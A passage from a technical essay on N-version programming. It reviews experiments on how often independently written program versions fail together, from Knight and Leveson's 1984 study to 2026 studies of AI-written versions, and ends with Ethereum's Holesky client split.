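A voter that picks the most common output, even without a majority, can do better if it has enough versions. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that voting over many samples fails if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each version has a 40% chance of producing the right output and a 10% chance of producing each wrong one, the right output wins with enough versions, even though most versions fail. The one-half rule is exact only when all wrong outputs match. But even when many wrong outputs are possible, versions can fail in the same way. On a multiple-choice benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

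The formulas also give averages over all the systems a source could produce, while a customer gets only one. Suppose θ is 0.5 on 0.2% of demands because half of all versions contain one particular fault. A set of three versions then has an even chance of including the fault at least twice. Half of all such systems never fail and the other half have a pfd of 0.002, so the average pfd is 0.001, although no individual system has that value. An installed program repeats its failure every time the demand comes up, whereas a model asked the same question again samples a new answer.

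Finally, θ changes as developers debug their versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the earlier models as snapshots and examines what happens when versions improve through testing. Each version becomes more reliable, but the versions may become less diverse. For example, if every team runs the same tests and fixes the faults they reveal, only faults that those tests missed remain in each version.

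## What experiments with human programmers found

Early experiments with several versions of a program mostly assumed that the versions would fail independently. In two of them, the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, which would hide any failure the versions shared. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with versions they ran in 1984, the year before Eckhardt and Lee published their model.

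### Twenty-seven programs for one missile-defence task

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for the same task, which came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, combines the answers in a 15-by-15 table, and uses the table to make the decision. Knight and Leveson checked 241 output bits, one for each table entry, each condition and the launch decision. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same task to coding agents in 2026.

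The students were told not to discuss the work with one another and sent their questions by email. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a separate set of 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version and made the accepted versions look more independent than they were.

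They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with the gold program's. Each input stood for an unusual radar event. If such events arrived every ten minutes, a million would represent about twenty years of service.

Individually, the programs did well. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

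But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. At least three failed on 704 of these, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson calculated how often coincident failures would occur if the versions failed independently. They multiplied the 27 individual chances of success to get the chance that no version fails, calculated the chance that exactly one fails, and subtracted both from 1. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 126 coincident failures in a million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations higher, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

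Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than the total suggests. Version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs and version 20 on 936, so by chance they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Version 7 failed on only 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 both failed on all of them. Version 7 came from Virginia and the other two from Irvine, so shared classes or conversations between the programmers cannot explain the match.

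Voting still greatly reduced failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) averaged over all possible sets of three versions from the experiment and found that a majority vote failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 698 for a single version, a 19-fold gain. If the 27 versions had failed independently, the gain would have been about 640-fold.

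### Two mistakes in geometry

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed on 883 inputs, while version 22 had only three faults but failed most often.

In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles, although the specification required comparing the angles themselves. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, because different angles between 0 and 180 degrees always have different cosines. But the cosine hardly changes near zero. The cosines of half a degree and one degree are 0.99996 and 0.99985, so a comparison to three decimal places treats the two angles as equal. The programs compared numbers to limited precision, as instructed, and therefore gave wrong answers in borderline cases.

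Another shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can pick one point as the corner and measure the angle between the lines to the other two. The points are on one line if that angle is zero (the other two lie in the same direction from the corner) or 180 degrees (they lie on opposite sides of it). More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another, all of them among the 231, because the rest of the two programs worked differently.

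The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions that contained it, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times. A shared fault therefore need not cause many coincident failures. Many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to an incomplete list of cases. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had helped clear of ambiguities. The students gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the job had been hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests may more easily catch mistakes unique to one programmer, so that mistakes common to several make up a larger share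 of the remaining faults.

### How far the result reached

The paper rejects independence only for this one problem and leaves open whether the result extends to others. Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming might still work, perhaps with more versions, but might be less reliable than the independence formula predicts. They advised against using it in life-critical systems until more evidence was available, and later restated this advice as applying to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. They acknowledged that their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and that faults in large systems often arise where components meet.

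Even so, the paper started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph published a series of objections, which Knight and Leveson quote at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", not N-version programming as his group at UCLA had developed it. The critics thought the task was too small, the testing too light and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose. They contrasted it with their own study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages and only one identical pair was found among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

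Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted identical faults when it should have counted coincident failures. This is the strongest part of their reply, because the cosine fault shows how poorly one count can substitute for the other. The UCLA papers also gave no failure rates for the six versions and reported no test of independence, so they could not contradict the earlier result.

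The published figures also favoured Knight and Leveson on program quality. Their average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they granted that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They had followed the definition of N-version programming in Avizienis's own papers, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had nearly the same design.

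Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson, like Eckhardt and Lee, had counted different wrong outputs as a failure of the whole system. The objection is fair for a system that can stop safely. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when one is needed has also failed, and that voting on each of the 241 bits separately had given identical results.

The complaint that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, but it applied equally to the UCLA experiments. Experience also gave little protection against shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

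The experiment could not show whether a stricter process would have reduced the overlap. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of what life-critical software needs. They asked for controlled experiments comparing development methods on the same task, and pointed out that none existed.

### The same task in 1985 and 2002

NASA had by then sponsored a larger experiment with a more disciplined process. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991) analysed twenty versions of a program that estimates the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors and has to keep working when some of them fail. Sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified the versions. Each version went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before more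 than 900,000 simulated uses.

Thirteen of the twenty versions failed at least once in those simulated uses, and up to eight failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson report that the team, which included Kelly and used a method close to UCLA's, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. On average, a single version failed on 0.6% of inputs and a majority vote of three versions failed on 0.02%, about one-thirtieth as often.

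Some evidence supports the critics' faith in testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a multiversion experiment with twenty programs in which testers found 61 distinct faults. Seven appeared in several versions, one in as many as fourteen, but most of the seven were trivial and proper testing easily exposed them. However, Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight versions, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures.

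Seventeen years after the NASA project, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong each wrote a version of the same program in C. They worked from a corrected specification, and each version had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, then ran the versions on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two versions failed on the same input 57 times, and no input caused more than two to fail.

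Knight and Leveson's formula predicts about 62 coincident failures for these four versions, so overall the Hong Kong versions failed together about as often as independent ones would. One pair was clearly linked, with 25 joint failures where chance would give about 8, but another pair had none where chance would give about 17. Every coincident failure involved version 34, a poorly organised program whose programmers had typed in some intermediate results for particular test cases instead of calculating them.

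Cai and colleagues estimate that three versions are about 15,000 times as reliable as one. This is too high, because they divide the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible sets of three, which counts each failing pair in only one set. Each pair belongs to 32 sets, one for each remaining version, and outvotes the third version in all of them. Counting all 32 lowers the estimate to about 450 times. Their model-based range of 900 to 20,000 has the same error, and correcting it gives a range of about 30 to 670.

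| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average version fails | Average majority of three fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, 1984 | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.000037 | 19 |
| NASA sensor task, 1985 | 20 | 920,746 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 |
| Sensor task in Hong Kong, 2002 | 34 | 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.000003 | 450 |

Cai and colleagues credit the improvement to the corrected specification, a cleaner development process and better training. Their result fits the view that process matters, but it cannot show which of these changes caused the improvement. Most versions had no failures in 100,000 inputs, so the result also provides no evidence about shared faults that cause failures less often than about once in 100,000 inputs.

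Before their programs were accepted, the Hong Kong teams made several of the same mistakes as the American teams of 1985. Four Hong Kong teams and eleven NASA teams forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits. In both projects the display module had the most shared faults, although it was one of the simplest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid it too little attention. A demand can therefore have a high θ because it looked easy and programmers neglected it.

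### Thousands of programs for one problem

Even 34 versions are a small sample for measuring rare overlaps. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) found a much larger one in the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid that sets programming problems and automatically marks the solutions. By May 2004 it had collected about 2.5 million submissions to some 1,500 problems, from people all over the world whose average age was about 22. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs submitted for a single problem.

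In one much-studied problem, the input includes two numbers, i and j, and either can be the larger. About 26% of the programs failed when i was larger because the programmers had forgotten to swap the two. The difficulty function was therefore at least 0.26 for every input with i larger than j. Van der Meulen sorted the 8,069 incorrect first submissions by the exact set of inputs on which they failed and found 1,012 different sets, only a few of which were common.

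Van der Meulen studied one-out-of-two pairs, which fail only when both programs fail. Among unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. As the programs became more reliable, their remaining faults became more correlated, and the reliability gain from pairing levelled off at around 100-fold on average. If two programs that each had a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 failed independently, the gain would be 10,000-fold. Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and Pascal) added only a little, even though Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in simple counting loops, where C and C++ programmers made many.

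These programs are short, from tens to a few hundred lines, and van der Meulen had no control over how people wrote them. Some authors probably submitted a correct program twice under different names. But the same general result held across many kinds of problem, which an experiment with a single specification could not show.

There is less evidence from professional code. Van der Meulen describes a comparison by Hatton and Roberts of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data. Given the same input and settings, the packages' results differed in the first or second decimal place because of software errors, and the differences were not random. Gashi examined bug reports for four database servers and found very few bugs that affected more than one product and none that caused more than two to fail. Neither study gives a figure comparable to those in the table, in Gashi's case because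 bug reports do not give failure rates.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

A 19-fold gain may be worth having even if independent failures would have given a 640-fold gain, but whether it is worth the price depends on what else the money could buy. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Les Hatton argued in 1997 that a fixed budget is better spent on three versions of ordinary quality than on one version made with the best available methods. Hatton compared the gain from voting with the gap between ordinary and state-of-the-art software, and concluded that voting gave the larger improvement. Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the reliability target rose.

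That last step assumes that voting gains more when the individual versions are better. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the launch interceptor data by removing the worst versions one at a time to simulate a better development process. With all 27 versions, the gain was 19-fold. It fell to 11 without the worst version and to 7 without the worst four, then climbed unevenly to 92 without the worst fifteen. They read the overall trend as support for Hatton. The gain fell at first because version 22, which accounted for about half of all failures, seldom failed at the same time as the others, so voting had already masked most of its failures.

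The NASA data suggested the opposite. The testers had simulated six conditions with different sensor failures, some much harder for the programs to handle than others. In the three conditions where an average version failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs, the gain from voting was only 2- to 5-fold. In the two conditions where versions failed most often, the gains were 64-fold and 12-fold. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. The NASA comparison also varied the difficulty of the inputs rather than the quality of the programs. But a simulation by Djambazov and Popov also found that failures became more dependent as versions improved, and van der Meulen later found the same in the Online Judge. A project therefore cannot assume that a gain measured on rough versions will remain after the teams debug them.

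In the launch interceptor experiment, eight of the 27 individual programs failed on fewer inputs than a majority vote of three did on average. Acceptance testing did not identify those eight, since every program had passed its 200-case test. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against a project happening to produce an unusually unreliable program. They found no reports of software design faults causing catastrophic failures in the safety-critical systems that used diversity, but they also found too little published data to show that the same effort applied elsewhere would have achieved less.

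Airbus used separately written software in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements.

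## What experiments with AI-written versions found

In 2026 several research groups measured how often AI-written versions of a program fail together. Ron and colleagues followed Knight and Leveson's experiment most closely. They gave the launch interceptor task to coding agents and changed little else.

### The launch interceptor task again

A coding agent is a language model running inside a harness, a program that lets the model edit files and run code. Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. Every agent received the original specification, fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no hints about algorithms. The oracle used to check the programs was a new Python reference program that passed 82 tests of its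 own.

As in 1984, a program had to pass 200 random cases to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, 5 produced one that crashed immediately, and 4 produced one that gave a wrong answer. The 48 versions then ran on the same million random inputs.

Individually, the AI-written versions did better than the students' programs. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, compared with 6 of 27 in 1984, and the average version failed on 387 inputs instead of 698. The Shape of Code suggests that the 1984 average was high because the programmers were students. That can't be the whole reason, since undergraduates also wrote the Hong Kong versions of 2002, and 30 of those 34 never failed.

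The AI-written versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. The gap was wider among versions in the same language. At least two failed together on 419 inputs in each of Python, Rust and Pascal, compared with an expected 24, 5 and 3 respectively.

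The number 419 recurs because of a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that encloses all three points, but many of the versions calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle is larger if the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees; otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, a circle of radius 5 encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

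The fault appeared in all three languages and in several harnesses. It is also hard to catch with a short acceptance test, because a version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to parts of the specification that are difficult or ambiguous. The circle conditions seem to be difficult but not ambiguous. The ambiguity is clearer in two conditions about angles, where some Gemini programs measured the angle on the other side of the corner. Like the students' cosine fault, this matters only because the programs compare numbers to limited precision.

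### Why voting helped only threefold

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible sets of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 to 130.99 per million inputs, a threefold improvement, compared with a 19-fold improvement for the students' programs.

The table below helps explain this. It is reconstructed from the averages, percentiles and group sizes that Ron and colleagues reported, and does not appear in their paper.

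| Number of versions | Failures of each, per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 419 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 1 | 969 |
| 1 | 10,469 |

Suppose that 18 versions contain the circumcircle fault and fail on the same 419 inputs. These are the sixteen in the third row and the two worst versions, which have other faults as well. Suppose also that the two versions with 10 failures fail on the same 10 inputs, and that no other failures overlap. A set of three then fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members have the circumcircle fault, which is true of 5,406 sets. Another 46 sets contain both versions with 10 failures. The average is

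(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99

which matches the published figure. The reconstruction also gives the published 429 coincident failures, and the published 11,844 sets that never fail.

Voting cut failures unrelated to the circumcircle from about 230 to almost zero, but it cut failures from the circumcircle fault by only a sixth, from 157 to 131. The worst version alone accounted for 218 of the original 387 failures (10,469 divided by 48). Other versions shared almost none of its failures, so the other two members of a set outvoted it.

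Voting could not do much better with that fault, because 18 of the 48 versions had it. The difficulty θ on those 419 inputs is 0.375, which is below one half, so voting helps slightly. Sets of five would still average about 111 failures. If the 48 versions had kept their individual failure rates but failed independently, sets of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures, a more than 1,000-fold gain.

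The worst version also makes the number of coincident failures look closer to chance than it was. That version failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Without it, only about 31 would be expected, but the other versions still failed together 429 times.

None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed. A project that picked just one of them would have had a perfect score on this test, the same as a project that picked three. The experiment can't show how reliably Codex would repeat this result, because it used only one task and each combination of model and language produced only one program. The task has also been in print since the 1980s, so some models may have seen it in training.

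### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination, producing about 200,000 programs. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. The analysis excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total.

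A system counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. By this measure, single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, sets of three with a majority vote had 0.90, and sets of five had 0.91. (The 0.88 is higher than one would expect, since only about 68% of the admitted programs passed every test. Perhaps it averages by problem or leaves out the edge cases.)

Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if each program's failures had been spread randomly across the tests. Sets of three programs achieved 43% of that gain, and sets of five achieved 44%. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so a test that is hard for every program shows up as correlation. This is the right comparison for a voting system, because variation in difficulty makes separately written versions fail together, though Nogueira and colleagues list it as a limitation.

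On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72% on edge cases.

The choice of problems affects these results. The 224 problems came from a collection of 1,651, each with 150 existing AI-written programs. Nogueira and colleagues removed 824 problems as too hard, because fewer than half of the programs passed a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy, because more than half passed nearly all of them. They also removed 255 problems with short solutions and 6 with more than one valid answer.

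Voting helps little on easy problems and very hard ones. The selection left only the problems in between, where voting helps most, so the rise from 0.88 to 0.91 probably overstates the gain it would bring across the whole collection. Because of this selection, 0.88 is also not an estimate of how often AI-written code works in general.

Sets of three programs from the same model had an average reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for sets from different models. With five programs, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. This difference comes from the admission test, which more of the strong models' programs passed, rather than from any advantage of using a single model. If 75 of a strong model's programs and 25 of a weak model's are admitted for a problem, the strong model's programs can make 67,525 different sets of three, and the weak model's only 2,300. The average for same-model sets is therefore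 mostly an average over strong models. Same-model sets gained much less reliability than mixed ones, relative to what each would have gained if its programs had failed independently.

The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.98, while the best mixture of two models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Combining two weak models, Ministral-3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, in sets of five gave worse results than the single programs did, as the one-half rule predicts when most versions fail in the same places.

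Nogueira and colleagues then examined about 650 of the partly correct programs to find their faults. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They tested whether values on a grid were connected by using overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of checking where the values were. These differences still help a voter, which only requires the versions to fail on different inputs, but 16 failure patterns do not imply 16 independent faults.

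### Pairing human and AI programs

Almeida and colleagues studied one-out-of-two pairs. They chose three tasks from the Online Judge, the website that van der Meulen used, and compared old human submissions with programs from 14 models. The models made as many as 24,800 attempts at each task.

They measured the gain from pairing, which is the average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a single program divided by the average pfd of a pair. If the two programs fail independently, the gain is 1/pfd. To see how the gain changes as programs improve, they removed the least reliable programs in steps and measured the gain at each lower average pfd. A dash in the table means their text gives no number.

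| Task | Average pfd of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One human, one AI | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| 3n + 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,900 | 11,500 | – | 10,000,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁶ | 330 | 657 | – | 1,000,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 10⁻⁵ | 2,093 | 1,206 | – | 100,000 |

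On Factovisors, where a program must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one gained about twice as much as pairing two human-written programs and more than three times as much as pairing two AI-written ones. But the mixed pair's gain of 407 is still about 250 times smaller than it would be if the two programs failed independently.

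Even the gain of 407 partly reflects how the figures are calculated. Each program ran on 5,000 tests, so any program that failed at all had a pfd of at least 1 in 5,000. In a pool with an average pfd of 1 in 100,000, at least 95% of the programs must therefore be perfect. A pair drawn from such pools can fail only if both programs are imperfect, so the gain would be at least 20 even if every imperfect program had the same fault.

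The largest gains seem to come almost entirely from this effect. For Factors and Factorials, the AI gain is 1,206, and 1,205 AI programs were perfect. By that point the pool apparently held only the perfect programs and one imperfect one, so a pair failed only if the draw picked the imperfect program twice. The gain of 11,500 for 3n + 1 is also close to the number of perfect AI programs, 11,503. Almeida and colleagues warn that the figures at the reliable end can be inflated.

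The individual tests give better evidence that people and AI fail differently. In the 3n + 1 task, many of van der Meulen's programmers forgot that i can be larger than j. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, exactly the number in which i is larger than j, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. Programs from the smaller open-weight models often failed on these tests too, so their failures overlapped much more with those of the human programs.

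Pairing human programs with programs written by open-weight models, which had different weaknesses, gave a reliability gain of more than 2.9 million on the 3n + 1 problem at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵. This is about 29 times the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Almeida and colleagues call the figure deceptive because the human program accounts for almost all of the pair's reliability.

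On Factors and Factorials, more than a fifth of the AI programs failed practically every test, possibly because they did not print the answer in the required format. Human programs did much better. But they were written before language models, and programmers who now write with AI help may share more of its mistakes.

### Newer models and larger programs

Newer models have overtaken those used in all three experiments. The strongest models in the launch interceptor experiment included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almeida and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with much weaker models, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models. Anthropic has released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 since Opus 4.6.

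In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 change requests each, taken from real open-source projects. The agents had to build each change on their own earlier work. Opus 4.8, from May 2026, completed 39% of the chains, while Opus 5.5, from September, completed 67%.

Better models still tended to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten models failed to complete 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one of the 280 chains would have fallen into either group. Cuadron and Gupta found that stronger models completed more of the requests, rather than different ones. This suggests that the difficulty function is still not flat, although the experiment did not test voting, and two agents can fail to complete the same chain for unrelated reasons.

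For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real code changes that had passed review and later turned out to contain a fault. They gave the original tasks to eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. One task was to change the order of two steps in a Python library. Some users supply the library with a generator, an object that produces its values only once. With the steps in the new order, the code read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. The eventual human fix was a single line, but none of the eleven models got the task right. A project with one version from each model would therefore have had no correct version.

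The largest recent attempt at multiple versions used them to find mistakes by comparing their behaviour, rather than to vote. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes five implementations of a drawing application, which one developer built with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in an estimated 120 to 160 hours of evening work. Four are written in Rust, Swift, OCaml and Python, and the fifth runs in a web browser. All five follow the same 23,000-line specification, which each program reads when it starts and uses to build its menus and panels, so they share much more than the launch interceptor programs did. Hickey reports no failure rates.

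The comparison worked well for finding gaps in the specification. In one case, a user moved a colour's saturation to zero and back up again. The Python and Rust versions lost the hue and returned red, while the OCaml and Swift versions restored the original colour. In another case, a user raised the black ink setting to 100% and lowered it again. Three of the four desktop versions erased the other ink settings, and one kept them. A majority vote would have chosen to erase them, but Hickey decided that keeping them was correct and changed the specification to require it.

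Hickey estimates that a second version exposes most such gaps, a third finds a few subtler ones, and further versions add little. But the checking was slow because a person had to compare the programs on screen. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) observes that the question of correctness has moved from the code to the specification. Thomas (2026), replying under the same title, points out that several language models may share weaknesses, as people with the same education do, and hopes for more research before anyone relies on the method in safety applications.

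### What makes versions fail differently

To get diverse versions, a developer can vary the model, the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues compared these options by measuring the gain from a vote among three programs as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

| What varies | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
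| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference, and all twelve models gained more from being combined with others than with themselves. The choice of partner also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 in sets of three and 0.69 in sets of five. Developers can find such a pair only by testing, because choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee a low overlap. In the launch interceptor experiment, among versions that failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different harnesses failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same harness.

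Changing the language helped less. Among the same launch interceptor versions, 55% of pairs in different languages had identical failures, compared with 63% of pairs in the same language. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found a similarly modest effect when models wrote formal specifications instead of programs. Pairs of wrong specifications in the same language had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. For pairs in two languages meant to draw out different errors, the rates were 22% and 6%.

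Almeida and colleagues rate the use of different programming languages more highly. On 3n + 1, at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 5 × 10⁻⁵, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java gave a gain of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for two AI programs drawn at random. But so few of those programs were imperfect that a handful of faults could account for the result. On Factovisors, at a pfd of 10⁻⁴, the same combination of languages gave a gain of 349, far below the 10,000 expected if the programs failed independently.

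At higher sampling temperatures, AI programs failed together less often on two of the three tasks, but fewer of the programs were usable. For Factovisors, the number of usable programs dropped from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest. Temperature did not affect the gain from pairing an AI program with a human one.

Changing the prompt hardly affected the diversity of the programs. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs from different prompts were almost as similar in text as programs from the same prompt, and they failed together almost as often.

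A prompt can still change how many faults a version has. Patel and colleagues told agents to consider edge cases that the task did not mention. The share of tasks completed without the later fault rose from 18% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 25% to 33% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 17% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 5. When five of the models received a description of the fault, they fixed it 91% of the time on average.

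## What the versions share besides their code

Teams that never see one another's code still work from the same specification. They usually also use the same settings, tests and libraries, and their versions read the same input data and send their outputs to the same voter. A mistake in any of these can make several versions fail together, even if the programmers made no mistakes of their own.

### Five programs and one address

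Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether, works much like N-version programming on a large scale. Each of its computers, or nodes, keeps a copy of the same chain of blocks, which record transactions. Every node runs an execution client, which carries out the transactions in a new block and checks whether the block is valid, and a consensus client, which exchanges votes with other nodes about which chain to follow. Several teams write clients of each kind. The votes come from validators, who have deposited ether as a stake, and a larger stake gives a vote more weight. When validators holding two-thirds of the stake have voted for a checkpoint on a chain, it becomes *justified*. Further votes make it final.

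On 24 February 2025, developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a public test network, and a validator's deposit soon split the network in two. According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025), three of the five execution clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) had the wrong address for the deposit contract, the on-chain program that receives validators' stakes. Those three clients accepted an invalid block that the other two, Erigon and Reth, rejected. Most validators relied on one of the three faulty clients, and only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain.

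EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that some of the faulty clients had an all-zero address and others had the main network's. A client that watches any wrong address misses the deposit, so the different mistakes led to the same wrong result.

Before Pectra, execution clients did not need the address, because consensus clients read the deposits. *EIP-6110* (Kalinin, Ryan and Davies, 2022), the specification for this part of the upgrade, gave that job to the execution clients. The address differs between networks, but the specification's configuration table lists only the main network's. According to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025), Besu used that address if a network's settings did not include one, so the omission caused no error message. Geth's developers say in *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they had not set an address for Holesky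 or for Sepolia, another test network.

The teams' earlier tests could not reveal the omission. EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* explains that developers' temporary test networks start from a configuration that includes the correct address. Other tests ran on copies of the main network, where Besu's default was correct.

A configuration setting usually has only one correct value, so the versions cannot each use a different one. But the teams can look it up separately and compare their results before the system starts. Ethereum's clients had no such check, which would have exposed the disagreement before any block depended on it. Besu's developers now recommend that a client refuse to start when a value is missing. Other developers proposed a common configuration format for all clients. A common file would prevent one team from forgetting an address, but a wrong address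 in the file would reach all five clients.

### Why the correct clients could not win

The teams soon corrected the address, but most of the stake had already voted for the wrong chain. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* puts support for that chain at 65% by 22:44 UTC, less than an hour after the upgrade, and at 71% when the network justified it. The teams behind two consensus clients, Lighthouse and Lodestar, shut down their own validators to stop the chain from becoming final. ChainSafe, which develops Lodestar, thinks an unrelated fault in the client may already have helped by keeping Lodestar validators with 5 to 6% of the stake offline at first.

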